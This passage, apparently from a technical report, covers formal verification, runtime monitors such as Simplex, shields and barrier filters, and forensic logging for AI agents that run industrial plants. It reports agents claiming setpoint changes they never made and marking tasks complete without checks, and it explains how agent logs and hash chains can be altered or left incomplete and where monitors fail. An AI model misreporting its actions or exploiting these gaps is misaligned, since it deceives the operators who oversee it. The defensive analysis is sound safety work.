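A suitable *h* is much harder to find when a plant has many variables. Researchers often train a second neural network to act as *h*, then check the conditions with a verifier. These networks can be tiny, and *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) tested some with five to ten neurons per layer. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which covers systems with random disturbances, guarantees that the conditions hold for every state but has handled at most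 five variables.

A verifier that divides the range of each variable into 100 parts has 10 billion cells to check for five variables and a trillion for six. A model of a distillation column that tracks the composition on each of 40 trays has at least 40 variables. Engineers can sometimes simplify such a model, but they must show that what they left out cannot make the plant unsafe.

*Vancomycert* also describes VerSAILLE, a method from another group that divides the work into two steps. Engineers first prove that the plant stays safe indefinitely under any controller whose commands satisfy certain limits. They then use a network verifier to prove that a particular controller satisfies those limits. The group demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance. For a plant, the main advantage is that engineers need to repeat only the second step after the supplier retrains the controller.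 That could take minutes or hours, whereas supporting the same claim by testing would take years of operation for each new version.

### Language-model agents

The competition included a benchmark with two small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had two or three layers and about 70,000 adjustable values, compared with billions in a large language model. The researchers who proposed them had simplified the networks to make verification easier.

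The other obstacle is that nobody can write a precise requirement for most of what such an agent does, and faster computers would not change this. An engineer can define a maximum pressure but has no formula for a sensible response to an unfamiliar fault. Zheng and colleagues conclude that direct verification of large models faces severe problems of both scale and specification. They recommend proving facts about the parts around the model, such as its interfaces and the monitor that checks its commands.

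In Joo and Kim's air-handling plant, for example, engineers could try to prove that the fixed safety layer never passes on a supply-air temperature outside 15 to 21 °C. That proof would hold for any text the model produced. It would not cover the changes that agents reported but never made, so engineers would need a separate requirement on the chamber's temperature for those.

### Gaps between a theorem and a safe plant

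The requirement may be wrong, as in an example from *ESBMC-PLC+*. A program runs motor A, waits, then switches A off and B on. Dantas and colleagues required that the two motors never run together and that B never run while A is off. Their tool quickly found that B could run while A was off, and they treat this as a dangerous defect in the program. They appear to have missed that the two requirements together forbid B from ever running, although the program is meant to start it. A program that never started B would satisfy both requirements.

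At CERN, the variable missing from the design document was found because the program didn't match the document. If the programmer had left it out too, the proof would have succeeded. Kim and colleagues found a shared mistake of this kind in the gripper program, where the same language model had written both the program and the properties used to check it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduce this risk by giving requirements, programming and verification to three independent teams.

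The model of the plant may also be wrong, in which case a valid proof about the model may not hold for the real reactor. Suppose deposits build up in the reactor's heat exchanger, and the controller removes only a fifth of the temperature difference at each step instead of half. The next difference is then 0.8*x* + *d*. If the temperature starts 8 degrees from the target and the disturbance is at its largest at every step, the difference grows to 9.4 and then 10.5 degrees, which is unsafe.

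*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for learning a barrier certificate together with a controller assume full knowledge of the system. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the model of a small drone is itself a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion. A proof about that model supports a claim about the real drone only if someone has also bounded the approximation error.

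Engineers can allow for such errors by making the disturbance term larger, but the requirement may then be impossible to prove. If disturbances in the original reactor model could reach 6 degrees, the temperature could move from 5 degrees off target to 8.5 and then 10.25. No barrier certificate could exist, because the model would be unsafe. The owner would have to improve the cooling, narrow the operating envelope or measure the plant more accurately.

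PLC proofs avoid much of this problem by assuming that the sensors could give any reading, but they can then establish only what the program does with its inputs. For example, they can show that the PLC closes the feed valve when the pressure reading is high, but not that closing the valve stops the pressure from rising.

Finally, the equipment in use may differ from what engineers verified. Many PLC checkers assume whole numbers can be any size, but some low-cost controllers store them in 16 bits, with a maximum of 32,767. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) explain in *ESBMC-Arduino* that multiplying a reading by 100 on such a controller overflows once the reading exceeds 327, so 328 gives −32,736 instead of 32,800. A tank's high-level alarm could then fail to sound because the calculated level is negative.

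The researchers checked 123 programs by other developers for this fault. When the tool allowed impossible sensor readings, it raised false alarms in 54 programs and found no real defects. The false alarms all disappeared once the researchers limited the readings to those the hardware could produce. The tool did find real defects in test programs they wrote themselves. The problem therefore seems rare in ordinary programs, but engineers can check for it with little effort.

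Many methods for verifying neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at each step, so a requirement that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may fail on the machine. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier verification competitions allowed small violations of the stated limits. In principle, judges could accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same problem. The 2026 rules no longer allow this, though borderline results can still depend on the software that runs the network.

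A faulty translation into the checker's language can be worse, because the check may appear to succeed. An earlier tool in the ESBMC series ignored the timers in a traffic-light program. In its model, the orange light never came on and the other outputs never changed, so the safety requirements held trivially. A simple precaution is to ask the checker to prove a claim that engineers know is false, such as that the orange light never comes on, because a successful proof would show that the model is wrong.

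### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a similar approach for powerful AI systems in general, called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop the necessary tools.

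Andrew Dickson argued in a critique the same year that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are unrealistic. He doubted that anyone could model the most worrying threats or measure the world accurately enough, and he did not expect advances in AI to solve these problems in time. Bloomfield and Rushby also regard the proposals as speculative.

Supporters of formal proof can reply that the guarantee explicitly applies only to a model of the plant, and that the model can include uncertainty. The model does not have to predict everything if it reliably covers the worst cases. A monitor can also compare the plant with the model during operation and switch to a simple controller when the two differ.

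A reactor is a much easier case than the threats that most concerned Dickson. Engineers know the main reactions, have instruments on the important variables and control what enters the vessel. It seems realistic to prove that a small controller keeps a simplified model of one reactor within its limits, and then to measure how far the reactor departs from that model. Dickson's objection is stronger for events that the equations leave out, such as corrosion or a block valve that a maintenance crew forgot to reopen. It is stronger still for a language-model agent that reads operators' messages, since the model used in the proof would have to include what people might write.

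### When AI writes the proofs

Formal proof has traditionally been expensive partly because few people know how to do it. By 2026, AI systems could write long formal proofs, which a separate and much simpler program checks step by step. Because the checker rejects any false step, a proof can serve as evidence even if the AI that wrote it is opaque and its reasoning is unreliable.

The same applies to barrier certificates. An AI system can suggest any function for *h*, and engineers can accept it if a trusted checker confirms the three conditions. Better guesses could save a lot of work, but the checker still has to cover every relevant state, which takes far more computation as variables are added.

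AI can also write the verification tools. A two-person team built Vibecheck in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it took second place in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers from it. This suggests that a small team can now build in weeks what used to take specialists years.

However, Vibecheck's answers are not proofs that another program has checked, so its users have to trust the AI-written code. Vibecheck correctly proved 1,947 requirements. If these were independent trials and the judges would have noticed every false proof, the result would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 650 at 95 per cent confidence. The judges may miss a false proof if no other tool finds a counterexample and nobody knows the answer in advance. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions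 to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove most of this uncertainty.

Proofs that take less work would help most where agents change often. A supplier could prove the same requirements again after each retraining, and an owner could refuse any version without a valid proof. The owner would still need evidence that the requirements and the plant model are right. An AI system can draft both, but it may put the same misunderstanding into both, as the language model did with the gripper program and its properties.

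Zheng and colleagues recommend checking AI-written specifications against the system's original requirements and its observed behaviour. For a reactor, process engineers would derive the pressure limit from the hazard analysis, and people independent of the agent's supplier would compare the model with measurements from the plant. AI-written proofs do little to reduce the cost of those measurements, which the owner has to repeat as the equipment ages.

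## What can a runtime monitor prevent?

A proof about a controller and its plant holds only while the plant behaves as the model predicts. A runtime monitor can use instrument readings to check this during operation. It can also protect a plant from an agent that engineers have proved nothing about, provided they can prove something about a simpler controller.

### A complex controller with a simple one behind it

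Many monitors follow a design called Simplex, which Lui Sha pioneered. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs: a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but not alter them. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct however the fast program works, even if a person takes its place.

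There is often no way to tell whether a command to a plant is the right one, so Simplex checks only whether a simple controller could still keep the plant safe after the command. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, call the states from which the simple controller could do this the recoverable region.

Suppose an agent runs the reactor from the barrier-certificate example, which is unsafe more than 10 degrees from its target temperature. The controller in that example, which halves the difference at each step against disturbances of up to 3 degrees, becomes the fallback. From 10 degrees away, the fallback controller would bring the temperature within 0.5 × 10 + 3 = 8 degrees at the next step, so it can recover from anywhere inside the limit. Each control cycle then has the following steps:

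1. The agent reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates the worst temperature that could follow.
3. If that temperature is in the recoverable region, the monitor sends the command to the plant.
4. If not, the monitor discards the command and the fallback controller takes over.
5. The monitor returns control to the agent once the temperature is well inside the region.

Suppose the reactor is 5 degrees above its target temperature. The monitor allows a command that adds 1 degree, because even the largest disturbance would leave the reactor only 9 degrees above the target. A command that adds 3 degrees could take it to 11 degrees above, so the fallback controller acts instead and keeps the temperature within 5.5 degrees of the target.

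The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, according to Sha. Its normal flight controller is complex, and a second controller uses simpler control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the second one can handle.

Sha sets three conditions for such a design. Faults in the complex controller must not corrupt the monitor or the fallback controller, the fallback controller must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the designers have assumed. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, addressed the first condition by running a neural controller and its safety functions in isolated parts of one computer. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. They warn that repeatedly switching between two controllers can cause instability, which is why the monitor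 in the reactor example waits before it returns control.

The fallback controller needs the most scrutiny. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers assume somebody has verified it and chosen the right moment to switch. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, add that existing design methods set no deadline for bringing the plant back on course. Without this verification and design work, a fallback controller gives the owner no guarantee.

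### When must the monitor act?

Suppose an agent fills a tank whose level must never exceed 4.00 metres, and the fallback is to close the inlet valve. The level rises at most 0.02 metres a second. The valve starts to move up to 5 seconds after the measured level reaches the monitor's threshold, then takes 30 seconds to close. The flow falls evenly to zero during that time, so the level rises at half its full rate on average. The gauge may also read up to 0.05 metres too low.

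| Source of the margin | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the valve moves | 0.02 × 5 | 0.10 |
| Flow while the valve closes | ½ × 0.02 × 30 | 0.30 |
| Gauge error | | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.45 |

The monitor must therefore start closing the valve when the gauge reads 4.00 − 0.45 = 3.55 metres. This calculation does not depend on how the agent reasons, or on whether it is a neural network, a language model or a person.

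The guarantee assumes that the gauge error is below 0.05 metres. If the gauge sticks at 3.00 metres while the tank fills at the full rate, the level passes the limit 50 seconds later and the monitor never acts.

A separate flow measurement could expose the fault. If the flow into the tank has raised the level by more than 0.10 metres and the reading has not changed, the gauge error must have exceeded 0.05 metres at some point. The monitor can then close the valve without knowing the true level. But the level rises by 0.10 metres before the monitor can detect the contradiction, so the normal threshold has to be lowered to 3.45 metres. Even with the lower threshold, this works only if the flow measurement is exact and the valve closes on command.

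### Buncefield

A stuck gauge and a disabled switch caused the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, on 11 December 2005. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the British regulators' account of the causes, a tank was filling with petrol overnight when its level reading stopped rising at 03:05. The tank kept filling, but none of the gauge's three high-level alarms could sound because the reading stayed below all of them.

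The tank also had an independent high-level switch that should have closed the incoming pipelines automatically. The switch's test lever had to stay horizontal, and a padlock was meant to hold it there. The installers apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in, or fall into, a lower position after a test, which disabled the switch.

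Petrol began to overflow by 05:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00, injuring over 40 people.

The gauge reading had not changed for two and a half hours before the overflow. Petrol was arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour, and later at 900. Even at the lower rate, the pipeline would have delivered about 1,400 cubic metres in that time, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when level readings and filling data disagreed. The supervisors could not easily make the comparison because they had no direct reading of the flow in that pipeline and nobody told them when it increased.

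The gauge had already stuck 14 times in just over three months, and staff sometimes cleared the fault by raising the gauge and letting it settle again. The control screen also showed an emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and some supervisors did not know it was unconnected.

An agent filling that tank would have received the same false reading as the supervisors, and so would a monitor that relied on the same gauge, however carefully engineers had verified the monitor's software. A plant's owner therefore has to test the whole chain from the sensor to the valve, confirm afterwards that the safeguard is back in service, and treat a recurring sensor fault as a reason to suspend the agent's authority.

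### Refusing, replacing or adjusting a command

Simplex hands the plant to another controller. Other monitors leave the agent in charge and deal with its commands one at a time.

An action gate allows or refuses each command, as the safety layer on the Korean air-handling plant did. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a stricter gate that checks conditions before and after every action. If a condition fails, the gate halts the robot and rejects all later actions, so the agent cannot override the halt. This suits a robot that is safe when still, but on a reactor, refusing every later command could block the one that restores cooling.

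A shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, or gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The inlet lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Six litres could enter in that time, so the shield stops the agent from opening the inlet when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

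Software computes the shield in advance by treating control as a game in which the plant always makes the worst move its model allows. A coarse model is enough if it includes everything the real plant can do. The shield must stay in place after training because the agent may still choose unsafe actions. In one version, when the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the agent receives the reward for the safe action, so it never has to learn to avoid the unsafe one.

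A control barrier function adjusts a command by as little as possible. Like a barrier certificate, it is a function *h* of the plant's state *x*, but the usual convention makes *h* positive on the safe side. If the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u* under a command *u*, the command must satisfy

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*).

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is a positive constant. The plant may approach the boundary quickly when it is far away, but the permitted speed of approach falls to zero at the boundary. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents the main theorem, that a plant with such a function can always be kept in its safe region. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) describes the usual filter, which chooses the command closest to the agent's proposal among those that satisfy the inequality.

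For the 4-metre tank, engineers could choose *h* = 4.00 − level. The inequality then limits the rate of rise to *α*(4.00 − level). With *α* = 0.02 per second, the filter allows full flow up to 3.00 metres, half at 3.50 and a tenth at 3.90. With *α* = 0.1, it allows full flow up to 3.80 metres. The level rises another 0.30 metres while the valve closes, so the tank would exceed its limit by 0.10 metres even with a perfect gauge and no delay, because the formula requires a faster cut in flow than the valve can make.

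Because of such limits, *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls it "notoriously challenging" to verify that a proposed function works. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) add that a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, which wears out actuators. There may also be no available command that satisfies all the filter's constraints.

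| Method | Response to an unsafe command | What engineers must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action gate | Refuses it | Rules about commands and plant states | The plant keeps its last setting, which may become unsafe |
| Shield | Replaces it | A model that includes everything the plant can do | The guarantee ends if the plant departs from the model |
| Barrier-function filter | Changes it as little as possible | The plant's equations and a valid *h* | A valid *h* is hard to find when actuators are slow or weak |
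| Simplex | Gives control to the fallback controller | A verified fallback controller and its recoverable region | A cautious estimate of the region causes needless switches |

The methods can be combined. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) give the untrusted software one chance to propose a better action before the safety layer overrides it. They prove that this preserves the safety guarantee if the check never passes an unsafe action, a safe action is always available, and the plant stays within the conditions where both are true.

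### What can a monitor tell from the past?

A monitor has only the history up to the present, which limits the requirements it can enforce. "The level never exceeds 4 metres" is suitable, because any violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. "Whenever the agent opens the drain valve, it eventually closes it" is unsuitable, because the agent might still close the valve however long it has been open.

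Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that, if its information is correct, a gate deciding whether to allow an irreversible action can enforce exactly those requirements whose violations it can recognise from a finite record. The record may include running totals, so a gate can stop an agent from moving a temperature setpoint by more than 3 degrees in a day.

A deadline makes the valve requirement checkable. If the agent must close the drain within ten minutes, the monitor can detect at ten minutes that it has failed. But a gate can't close the valve. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that a gate can stop a software agent from taking a wrong action but can't make it take the right one, so the failures that remain are omissions. The setpoint changes that the air-handling agents reported but never made were omissions of this type.

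A fallback controller can take actions as well as block them, so the method of Maderbacher and colleagues also covers requirements with deadlines, provided that the fallback controller takes over early enough. If the drain valve must be closed within ten minutes and takes 30 seconds to close, the fallback controller has to start by nine and a half minutes.

Some requirements also depend on facts that no instrument measures. Suppose the agent may open a vessel only after an operator has approved it. A language model that has to judge whether a sentence in the shift log is an approval will sometimes be wrong. A monitor can meet any target for missed violations by refusing everything, but Ray shows that the available information fixes the best possible trade-off between missed violations and false refusals, and that combining several judges with the same information cannot improve on it.

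It is better to record approvals in a form that ordinary software can check. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), application code rather than the language model determines whether an approval is valid. The monitor blocked an incident-response agent from making a destructive repair when approval was missing and when it had expired. Each case was run only once, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not how reliable it is.

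A monitor's refusals also affect what the agent does next. Ray shows that engineers may therefore be unable to predict how a monitor will perform from recordings of the agent running without it. They have to test the two together.

### Estimating the chance of failure

A monitor can also estimate what an agent's behaviour will lead to. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes software that observes an agent's actions and builds a Markov decision process, a model that lists states, possible actions and the probability that each action leads to each next state. After each update, a model checker calculates quantities such as the probability that the agent will eventually succeed. If a result crosses a threshold, the software can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

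Koohestani demonstrates AgentGuard on an agent that repairs computer programs. In the example, after forming a hypothesis about a bug, the agent searches the code 75 per cent of the time and looks for similar functions the other 25 per cent. AgentGuard uses many such frequencies to estimate the chance of a successful repair and the expected number of steps. A high expected number suggests that the agent is repeating steps without making progress.

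On a plant, such a system might detect that an agent has begun to need more corrections after each change of feed. It would provide much weaker evidence about rare accidents. If 1,000 visits to a state have produced no dangerous outcome, the true probability of one could still be as high as about 1 in 330, at 95 per cent confidence. Koohestani accepts that the method cannot prove anything about paths it has not observed.

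Developers also have to define the states by hand. If they leave out the condition of a heat exchanger, the software will average the agent's results across clean and fouled equipment, and the estimate may be reassuring even when the exchanger is most fouled. AgentGuard is therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate an agent or reduce its authority than for supporting the failure rate in a safety case.

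### When stopping is dangerous

Every method that takes control from the agent needs a safe state to put the plant in. For the tank, closing one valve may be enough, but a reactor halfway through receiving an ingredient is harder to make safe because the reaction continues.

*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article about industrial robots, argues that engineers should approve an exit for each stage of an action. Existing standards for machine states and batch procedures may already define some exits, but somebody has to check that they cover every stage. For the reactor, the exit during heating might be to hold the temperature. During feeding, it might be to stop the feed while the coolant and stirrer keep running.

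Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes between a fault and the withdrawal of the agent's authority. An operator may withdraw authority while the plant is healthy, and an emergency shutdown would then create an unnecessary risk. He recommends withdrawing authority at random points in tests and comparing the result with the approved exit. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator. On a chemical plant, they would need to do most of this in simulation.

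A single fallback controller may not cover every stage of operation. Jäger and colleagues propose using several, with a monitor that chooses among those able to recover from the current state. They tested this on a wheeled robot that followed a path. Choosing a controller took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, so computing time need not be an obstacle. Proving which states each controller can recover from would be much harder for a chemical plant.

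### Dangerous combinations and slow change

Steps that are each permitted can cause harm in combination. An agent with a 1-degree limit on each change can raise a reactor's temperature by 10 degrees in ten commands. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a gate that would catch this by keeping a running ledger for each resource. A ledger of temperature changes would not catch an agent that lowers the coolant flow and then raises the feed rate, if each change is acceptable alone. To catch that, the monitor needs a model of how coolant flow and feed rate together affect the reactor.

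Slow drift is harder to notice because the monitor's assumptions may stop being true. If the tank gauge loses a centimetre of accuracy a month, its error can exceed the allowance after five months. The fallback controller can deteriorate too. Suppose fouling weakens the reactor's fallback controller, as in the earlier example, so that it removes only a fifth of the difference from the target at each step. Five disturbances of 3 degrees in the same direction would then make the reactor unsafe, even if it started exactly on target. The monitor would still treat the whole safe range as recoverable, although no part of it is. Regular tests of the cooling system would reveal this, but a record of the agent's good behaviour would not.

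Monitors that each work correctly alone can also fail when a plant has several agents. Suppose two reactors share a cooling-water supply, and each reactor's fallback controller needs up to 60 per cent of it. If hot weather pushes both reactors towards their limits at once, the two controllers could need up to 120 per cent of the supply. The owner must either add a monitor for the shared supply or reserve enough water for both reactors.

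A monitor may also approve one agent's command and then let a second agent change the plant before the first command takes effect, so the approval is based on an outdated state. The monitor should either lock the equipment between the check and the write or repeat the check immediately before writing.

### Needless shutdowns

Engineers can reduce missed dangers by making the monitor more cautious, but it will then raise more false alarms. A monitor that checks every 5 seconds makes about 6.3 million checks a year. If it wrongly intervenes once in a million checks, it will do so about six times a year. Suppose each intervention shuts the reactor down and 1 in 100 restarts causes a dangerous excursion. The monitor would then add about 0.06 excursions a year, more than half the limit of 0.1 set for the agent in the reactor's safety case. Frequent false alarms also give operators a reason to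 switch the monitor off.

Much of the excess caution comes from how engineers calculate the recoverable region. They include only states from which they have proved recovery, and errors in the calculation make that region smaller than the real one. Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small proven region and enlarge it during operation. When the agent tries to leave the region, the fallback controller takes over while software tries to prove that the controller could also have recovered from the state the agent was heading for. If the proof succeeds, the monitor allows that state next time. This can reduce interruptions to the plant without weakening the guarantee.

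Bansal and colleagues give the agent a second chance with the same aim. They improve on an earlier design for self-driving vehicles, in which the safety layer could only order a full stop and sometimes slowed the vehicle even when the learned software had made no mistake.

### Work with no fallback controller

Some industrial agents change designs and engineering records instead of setpoints. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that "no single safe controller necessarily exists" for this work. In its example, an agent redesigning a battery cooling plate has to replace eight channels 1.5 millimetres wide with twelve 1.6 millimetres wide, simulate the new plate at two flow rates, and request an update to the official design.

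The design program may report a successful save when the channels are still 1.5 millimetres wide. The simulator may then use the old geometry and produce a convincing report about the wrong plate. Every command was permitted and every tool reported success, so a monitor that checks only commands would not intervene. No simple controller could take over and finish the design safely.

Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting what actually changed after each step and linking every result to the exact version it describes. Before the new design becomes official, software should check that nobody has changed the current one in the meantime. The nearest equivalent to a safe state is to keep the approved design in force. This keeps an unfinished plate out of the factory, but it does not help if the approved design is faulty.

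Wang and colleagues' prototypes made no hazardous changes in 29 test cases. They say this measures conformance to a fixed set of specifications, not the probability of safety. Even if the cases had been independent samples of real work, 29 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. They also found that one of their software adapters reported a match when the record contained evidence of a mismatch, so the checks need testing as much as the agent does.

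### Does a good monitor make the agent's internals irrelevant?

The claim is very nearly right for the tank, because the limit is measurable, the worst rate of rise is known, and one valve can prevent an overflow whatever the agent commands. If engineers have verified the monitor, gauge and valve, an explanation of how the agent chose its commands would add nothing to the proof that the tank will not overflow. Supporters of Simplex can fairly call this an advantage over methods that have to be repeated whenever the supplier changes the model.

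A runtime monitor cannot be relied on to prevent a hazard that nobody has written down, that the sensors cannot detect or that the fallback controller cannot deal with. For example, a monitor that measures only a tank's level will not stop an agent from sending the wrong chemical into it. The agent's internals could matter a great deal in such cases, because they determine whether it tends to make such mistakes. Whether engineers can learn anything reliable from the agent's stated reasoning is a separate question.

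The agent also affects how often the monitor has to intervene. Suppose the monitor and fallback together fail on 1 demand in 100. With no other protection, an agent that needs them once in ten years would cause 0.001 accidents a year, and one that needs them every week would cause about 0.5. An agent that saves energy by running close to a limit may create many demands, and it will operate where small errors in the monitor's model matter most.

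The owner should therefore count every intervention, including those that ended harmlessly, and set a rate above which the agent loses its authority. The owner also has to justify the figure of 1 in 100. If the monitor is part of an ordinary control system, IEC 61511 allows credit for no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, so the weekly demands would count as about five accidents a year. To claim a larger reduction, engineers must build the monitor and fallback as a safety function, which is far more realistic for a level switch and a valve than for the agent.

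## What can a forensic record establish, before and after an accident?

To count a monitor's interventions or find out what caused one, an owner needs a record of what the agent and the plant did. The agent's own software usually writes that record, which makes it weak evidence if anyone disputes what happened. On the Korean air-handling plant, for example, agents reported setpoint changes they never made, and only the safety layer's separate log showed that these reports were false.

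### Why the agent's own log is weak evidence

A language-model agent runs inside a harness, the software that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and records what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep their record in a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

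A log can mislead even if nobody has tampered with it. One widely used coding harness accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in those records showed the gap. If an industrial harness did the same, an agent that had tried to change three setpoints at once would appear to have tried to change only one.

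Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues gave language models both original records and copies with one careful alteration. One model flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered copies and 42 per cent of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority in groups of three, flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the originals.

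A log can also make a request look like a completed action. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 sessions of coding agents on one developer's workstation. Of 3,548 edits the agents requested, 40 never received confirmation of success, so a log of requests alone would show them as done. The agents also marked 322 tasks complete after editing files, 58 per cent of them without any check in between. One developer's sessions are a poor guide to error rates on a plant, but plant records need the same distinction between request and result. The record of a setpoint change should have separate entries for the request, the PLC's stored value and the measured response of the process.

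### Integrity and completeness

A record has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if none are missing. Hash chaining protects integrity. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes if the text changes. The code for each entry *e*ᵢ also covers the code of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by *e*ᵢ)

If somebody changes an old entry from "coolant valve 40 per cent" to "60 per cent", its code changes and the rest of the chain no longer matches. But someone who controls the whole system could recalculate the rest of the chain. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys of their own product could rewrite history and sign it again. Only a person with an earlier copy could detect the change, so the owner should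 regularly send the latest code to somebody outside the company.

A forensic record can contain false entries and still pass a hash-chain check. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave the model's reply out of the record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others, and the hash chain passed verification in all 28.

A chain that has lost its newest entries also passes verification, because the remaining links are intact. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested software that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may run and records the decision before answering. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full disks, every decision the software returned was in the record. Shaw then set the database to confirm entries before they reached the disk. Over five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that the agent's side had already received, and every chain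 still passed verification.

Shaw's software does not give a decision it cannot record, and an agent under strict settings then cannot act. On a plant, a full disk could therefore block a command that the process needs. It would be safer to hand control to the fallback controller when the recorder fails. Speed is unlikely to be a problem for supervisory control. On one laptop, a single customer's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second, far more than an agent that changes setpoints every few minutes would need.

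Even a complete list of decisions does not show what happened. During the faults, the software recorded 287 decisions that never reached the agent's side and another 4,548 that arrived after that side had stopped waiting. An investigator who took "allowed" to mean "carried out" could be wrong about any of these decisions.

Sequence numbers can reveal omissions. Each channel, such as commands to one PLC, numbers its entries, so a jump from 411 to 413 means that entry 412 is missing. Shaw's records had sequence numbers, but the crash erased the count along with the entries, and the numbering resumed from the earlier point. The component that issues the numbers therefore has to store its count separately from the entries. Numbering also covers only recorded channels, so it leaves no gap when a technician plugs a laptop straight into the PLC and changes a limit.

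### The plant as a second witness

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an agent's own log cannot establish that the agent always followed a rule. Suppose an agent may open a drain valve only with an operator's approval. In one possible history, it opened the valve twice with approval. In another, it opened the valve a third time without approval and left that out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody who reads only the log can tell which history happened.

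To tell them apart, an auditor needs a record kept by somebody else in which every opening of the valve must appear. Zhao recommends that the owner name in advance who will keep this record, along with the exact rule, the period and the test that will decide the matter. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

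Dai and colleagues tested keeping a second record of coding agents' activity, written by software outside the harness. This software logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared this log with the harness's own record, counting anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or alteration. With the rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 untouched records.

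In a harder experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the record received the result. The log of model traffic therefore showed a false pass. The process log still contained the test's original failure code, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs that had one, with no false alarms in 14 others.

On a plant, measurements can serve the same purpose as that failure code. Many plants store them in a data historian, a database of readings over time. Suppose the agent's log shows that it closed a tank's inlet valve at 02:10, but the historian shows the level still rising at 02:20. If the PLC has no record of the command, the agent probably never sent it. If the PLC received the command but the valve's position sensor shows no movement, the valve or its actuator failed. If the valve closed and the level rose anyway, liquid may have been entering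 by another route.

This comparison needs synchronized clocks, because a PLC clock that is two minutes fast can make an effect appear to come before its cause. The agent must be unable to change the historian, and the historian must store readings often enough to catch a brief valve movement. Keeping the historian in a separate database does not guarantee that its measurements are independent. If the agent and the historian read the same stuck gauge, as could have happened at Buncefield, both will have the same wrong level.

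### HANSARD

The most detailed design for such a record is HANSARD (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, August 2026). *HANSARD* assumes that "the record is produced by the suspects". An agent may expect an investigation and act to mislead it, and part of the logging system may help the agent do so. Sardianos and colleagues have not built the system or tried it on any agent.

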